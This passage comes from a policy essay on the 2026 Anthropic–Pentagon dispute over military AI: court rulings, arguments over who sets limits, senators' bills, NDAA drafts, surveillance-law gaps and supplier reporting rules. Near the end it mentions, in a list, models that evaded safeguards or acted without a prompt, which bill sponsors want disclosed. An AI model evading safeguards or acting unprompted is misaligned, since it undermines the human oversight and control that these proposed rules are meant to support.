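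Other officials were more receptive to Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model that it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks with the White House about it. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos. The agency is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while the rest was under orders to remove the company's models. Lin saw this as evidence that the government didn't really believe Anthropic would sabotage its systems. Mythos may instead have been too useful for the government to refuse, whatever it thought of Anthropic.

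Anthropic told Lin's court that it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers if all the measures took full effect. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency.

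The company nevertheless kept growing. In court, the government cited its higher valuation and reports from April and June 2026 of rising revenue to argue that the designation had done no real damage. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures after only four weeks. The growth doesn't show what would have happened if every defence contractor had been forced to choose between Claude and the military.

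### Did the limits hold?

Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions in the talks, but it refused to sign away these two limits when the defence secretary threatened to cut it off from the whole federal government. That refusal is much stronger evidence of commitment than a published policy.

It is less certain that Anthropic would have kept both limits unchanged. Michael wrote his "very close" email after reading Amodei's latest draft, but Lin's ruling doesn't reproduce that draft, so either side might have been about to compromise.

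The limits did little to restrict the Pentagon. Other companies agreed to "any lawful use" within weeks, and the Pentagon can use their models where Anthropic would have refused. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon had planned to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, so it is unclear whether the limits ever prevented anything.

Other companies might not be able to do the same. Anthropic had growing commercial sales, a reputation built on safety and the money to fight two lawsuits at once. A start-up that earned most of its revenue from defence work could go bankrupt before a court ruled.

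The case also leaves open whether a company can protect itself by turning down a contract term quietly. If Lin is right about the government's motive, a company that did so might have lost only the contract. But staying quiet would not have helped if the D.C. Circuit is right that the refusal itself was enough.

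## Who should set the limits on military use of commercial AI?

The court rulings on Anthropic concern what the Pentagon may do to a supplier whose terms it rejects. They don't settle who should decide how the military uses commercial AI. The Trump administration says the executive should decide, Anthropic argues that suppliers should have a say, and several senators want Congress to write the rules. All three can have a role, since Congress can pass a law, the Pentagon can add stricter policies, and a company can still refuse to sell. Conflict arises when a supplier sells a model on terms that forbid something the law allows.

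### The case for the executive

Thayer argues that "those most accountable to the American people" should set the terms of war, not "profit-seeking corporations", because voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but not the chief executive of an AI company. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to one becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". President Trump put it more bluntly when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey the company's terms of service "instead of our Constitution".

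The two sides are closer than this language suggests, since Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. They disagree about whether a company may attach conditions to a sale. If a product is as hard to replace as Claude was, a condition that officers can't escape in the middle of a war does function rather like a veto.

But suppliers already restrict what armed forces can do with equipment they have bought. Manufacturers often keep the technical data that soldiers need to repair their equipment. The House and Senate drafts of the next defence bill both contain "right-to-repair" provisions to address this, according to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Congress is treating the restriction as a problem of procurement law, not as evidence that the manufacturers threaten national security. Thayer could reply that a repair clause governs who may fix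 equipment, not how the army may use it.

Accountability also requires voters to know what their government is doing. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed by the ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic, describes a case in which they didn't. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every phone call to, from or within the United States. The law let the government demand records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations, and officials had secretly decided that this meant virtually all of them, because a few might prove useful later. A secret court and some members of Congress knew, but voters didn't find out until the former contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. Congress voted to end it two years later.

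The executive can also change its own policies quickly. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days also requires a review every year. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to change purchasing rules so they could adopt the most advanced models rapidly. Yearly review is sensible for a technology that changes every few months. But if the Pentagon can rewrite a limit each year without anyone else's consent, the people it protects can't rely on it for long.

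### The case for suppliers

A company's best argument for having a say is that it knows how its product fails, as Anthropic argued in its talks with the Pentagon. But the customer learns some of the most important facts about those failures, which the supplier would be unlikely to discover in its own office. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that Maven correctly identified tanks only 60 per cent of the time in early testing, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow.

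Technical knowledge also supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons much better than its limit on mass surveillance. Unreliability is a good reason to keep a model out of such a weapon, but most people who object to mass surveillance would object even more if the software worked perfectly.

The other argument for suppliers is that nobody has to sell. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology trade associations argued that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding. They wrote that if agencies may do this, technology firms will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk. Their members were already trying to work out whether they had to rebuild products made with Claude's help. The associations were defending the freedom to bargain, a more modest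 position than saying companies should set the limits of war.

The warning that firms would leave looks overstated so far. Nine days after the associations filed their brief, the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use". Smaller firms, which a designation could hurt much more, may behave differently.

Those eight agreements are also the main reason to doubt that a supplier's limits protect anyone. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer discussed a government version of xAI's Grok in a sworn declaration in June 2026. The model had contributed to work in Maven that supported strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. The Pentagon therefore had a competitor's model in the same targeting system during the war, when it was supposed to be phasing out Claude.

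A company can still have good moral reasons to refuse military uses of its AI, just as a surgeon can refuse to perform an operation without proving that every other surgeon will refuse too. Those reasons justify the surgeon's own conduct, but they don't give patients a reliable rule.

A company's ethics also depend on who owns it, as the different records of xAI, Google and Anthropic on weapons work show. In 2022, by his own account, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Some people thought the refusal prudent and others thought it disgraceful, but voters in Ukraine and the United States had no say in it. Anyone who defends a supplier's right to refuse, including Anthropic's supporters, also has to accept refusals by suppliers whose judgment they trust less.

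### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress are elected too, so Thayer's accountability argument applies to them as much as to the president. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and a statute is public and binds the next defence secretary. Some retired officers want Congress to act. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, who thinks that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum".

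Senators introduced at least six bills on military AI in the first half of 2026:

| Bill | Senators | Main rule | Notable detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons (D), Reed (D) | Testing and certification, with more human judgment where lives are at risk | Exempts some supervised weapons that the defence secretary finds "safer and more reliable", unless Congress objects |
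| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff (D) | A designated commander is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | Requires tests with a realistic civilian presence |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin (D) | Bans AI in nuclear launches, domestic surveillance and lethal force without human judgment | The secretary can waive the last ban |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand (D) | Similar bans, plus continuous monitoring | Also bans AI for targeting nuclear weapons |
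| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly (D) | Designers must help operators understand and control a weapon | The Pentagon must keep records of targeting decisions |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly (D), Cotton (R) | The Pentagon must study how AI affects its operators | Asks whether people lose skills they need to check the machine |

Gizmodo reported that Schiff's bill would also protect whistleblowers. This protection could matter because insiders may be the only people who can tell Congress about a breach on a classified network.

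Senator Slotkin's bill shows how hard it is to write an absolute rule. The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a one-page summary from her office, says some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". But the bill would let the defence secretary waive the ban on autonomous killing in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon made no more errors than a trained operator. Making the waiver depend on the weapon's merits may well be the better rule, but it gives up the principle in the case where armies are most likely to want an exception.

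### The annual defence bill

These proposals are most likely to become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, a policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. Arms Control Today reports that the draft's text on autonomous weapons and AI largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

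The draft would turn the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define it more fully. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. Systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses, and would have to train staff to question and override AI systems. According to Just Security, these rules would cover both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, including many of the decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

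The Senate draft also contains Slotkin's three bans but omits her waiver. Even so, the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update Directive 3000.09, with requirements on testing, human responsibility and records. It would also extend the policy to software that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, and set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. ARI, the group behind the "five-second rule", complained that the House's first draft did nothing to strengthen human control over autonomous weapons.

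Neither version had become law by mid-October. The full House had passed its bill, but in the Senate only the committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 23 July, Senate leaders had withdrawn a motion to take up the bill (BillTrack50 2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still pressing for the safeguards in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The two chambers normally agree on a compromise and vote on it in December or January, and negotiators can drop any of these provisions before then.

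Congress has done less about supplier designations. An amendment by Representative George Whitesides, listed by the House Armed Services Committee, covers domestic suppliers that hold a facility security clearance, as Anthropic did. It would require the Pentagon to notify these companies when it acts on a supply chain risk, let them respond, and report more to Congress. This would improve the procedure but not change what counts as a risk, the point on which Anthropic lost in Washington. According to Legis1, a Congressional Research Service report suggested that Congress might review the designation power itself as it applies to American companies.

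### Can a statute keep up?

Critics of legislation usually say it is slow, and last year's defence act supports them. It requires the Pentagon to create a standard way to assess its AI models by June 2027, including whether they comply with ethical principles, and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year. The act also defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, so the assessments could omit a very powerful tool used by a small targeting cell.

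A detailed law could also become obsolete and then be hard to amend. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress make any strict rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, so that it has to review them. That would help, but the Pentagon could wait for an inconvenient rule to lapse.

A more serious weakness is that the bills rely heavily on a person's approval without saying how much time or information that person needs. Recent reporting on the Minab school strike, cited by Just Security, indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If so, human control did not prevent the children's deaths. The Senate draft's records and incident reports could help investigators after such a strike, but the Senate bills don't systematically require anyone to assess the likely harm to civilians before deploying an AI system.

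Congress also needs someone to enforce its standards. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon's office for operational testing would check that systems work in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### What surveillance law leaves open

Congress has a particular reason to act on domestic surveillance, because existing law permits more than the word "lawful" suggests. ACLU and CDT describe several gaps:

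- The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena before an agency can demand certain records from a phone or internet company. It doesn't cover data brokers, so an agency can buy similar records without asking a judge.
- The Pentagon maintains that these purchases also fall outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main law on intelligence wiretaps.
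- In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of a person's phone location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency calls that decision "narrow" and argues that it doesn't address purchased data.
- A 2016 Pentagon manual lets intelligence staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe the department needs it. The manual counts information that anyone can buy as publicly available.

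AI makes these gaps more important. Suppose the Pentagon buys a file showing the movements of thousands of phones, with no names attached. Analysts could identify some owners by hand, for example by checking where each phone is kept overnight, but it would take weeks. An AI system could match phones to names far faster, add social media posts and browsing records, and produce a profile of each person. Every step might be lawful under the Pentagon's reading, so the two groups consider a contract for "all lawful uses" inadequate.

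The ACLU and CDT are campaigning organisations and wrote their brief to help Anthropic, but much of their evidence on this point comes from the government's own letters, manuals and memoranda. The best counterargument is that advertisers and foreign spies can buy the same data, so a ban on purchases would leave American analysts knowing less than their rivals while doing little for anyone's privacy. This is a better defence of buying the data than of the profiles, because the government, unlike an advertiser, can use a profile to put someone on a watchlist.

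The Senate draft would ban military use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Read broadly, the ban would stop the phone project wherever the data came from. It would also protect foreigners who live in the country, whom Anthropic's limit doesn't cover. But Arms Control Today finds the draft's protections less specific than those in rival Democratic bills, so government lawyers may be able to interpret them narrowly. A rule for the military also presumably wouldn't bind the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, which both use tools that monitor social media on a large scale.

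### Ways to narrow the exclusion itself

The American bills would add rules only for US armed forces and would not change the clauses that exclude military uses from general AI principles and laws. Critics of those clauses mostly want to narrow them, not to apply the same rules to military targeting as to hiring software.

Lawmakers could adopt ECNL's proposal to make a ministry justify each national security exemption, and combine it with duties suited to each system's risks. The Senate draft would similarly tailor duties within the Pentagon, sorting systems into two tiers by danger to life and setting a level of human judgment for each. But if the file is secret, the ministry may be the only body able to judge its own request, and the justification could become a formality. Tailored duties would therefore work best for recruitment or repair software, where a ministry has little to keep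 secret.

Another option is to apply civilian rules to a dual-use model before anyone adapts it for military work. Cheverton's case for shared technical standards and Ajanovic's complaint that regulators see military systems too late both support parts of this idea. The company would test and document the model when training it and give the records to every buyer, including defence ministries. The AI Act probably does some of this already, because its military exclusion covers systems, not models.

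Adaptation can invalidate earlier tests, because a model that passed them may behave quite differently after a ministry has retrained it on drone footage and removed many of its refusals. Early testing would catch faults in the shared model, which would be useful to both hospitals and armies, but it would reveal little about how well the ministry's version picks targets.

Inspectors with security clearance could examine that version. Britain has a precedent in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office inspects how the intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers and publishes a yearly report. An equivalent for military AI could read classified test results, interview operators and, without naming targets, tell the public how often systems failed. The Senate committee's closest proposal is to rely on the Pentagon's testing office, which has the necessary clearances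 but belongs to the department it examines. The proposed budget cut shows how easily that department could weaken it. An office outside the ministry would be more independent, though it would still need the ministry's cooperation to find out which systems exist.

Procurement conditions are the easiest change to make, because a government can impose them as a buyer without amending any general law. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed some, which Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes. Their bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These suppliers would have to:

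- disclose their security practices, who can reach a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt
- report a national security incident, such as the theft of those weights, within 72 hours
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete

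Banks supports the bill as protection against spies and insiders, while Gillibrand wants "commonsense guardrails", so the bill is more likely to attract both parties than a ban on a type of weapon would be. It would also give the Pentagon some of the information that a civilian regulator gets under the AI Act.

But these conditions restrain the seller much more than the buyer. The Pentagon would write the detailed rules, receive the reports and decide what to do about them, and it could still use the model for anything lawful. Under the reporting rules Vincent describes, a supplier would have a week to tell the Pentagon about a dangerous flaw, but the Pentagon would have no matching duty to warn the supplier about a flaw that soldiers had found.
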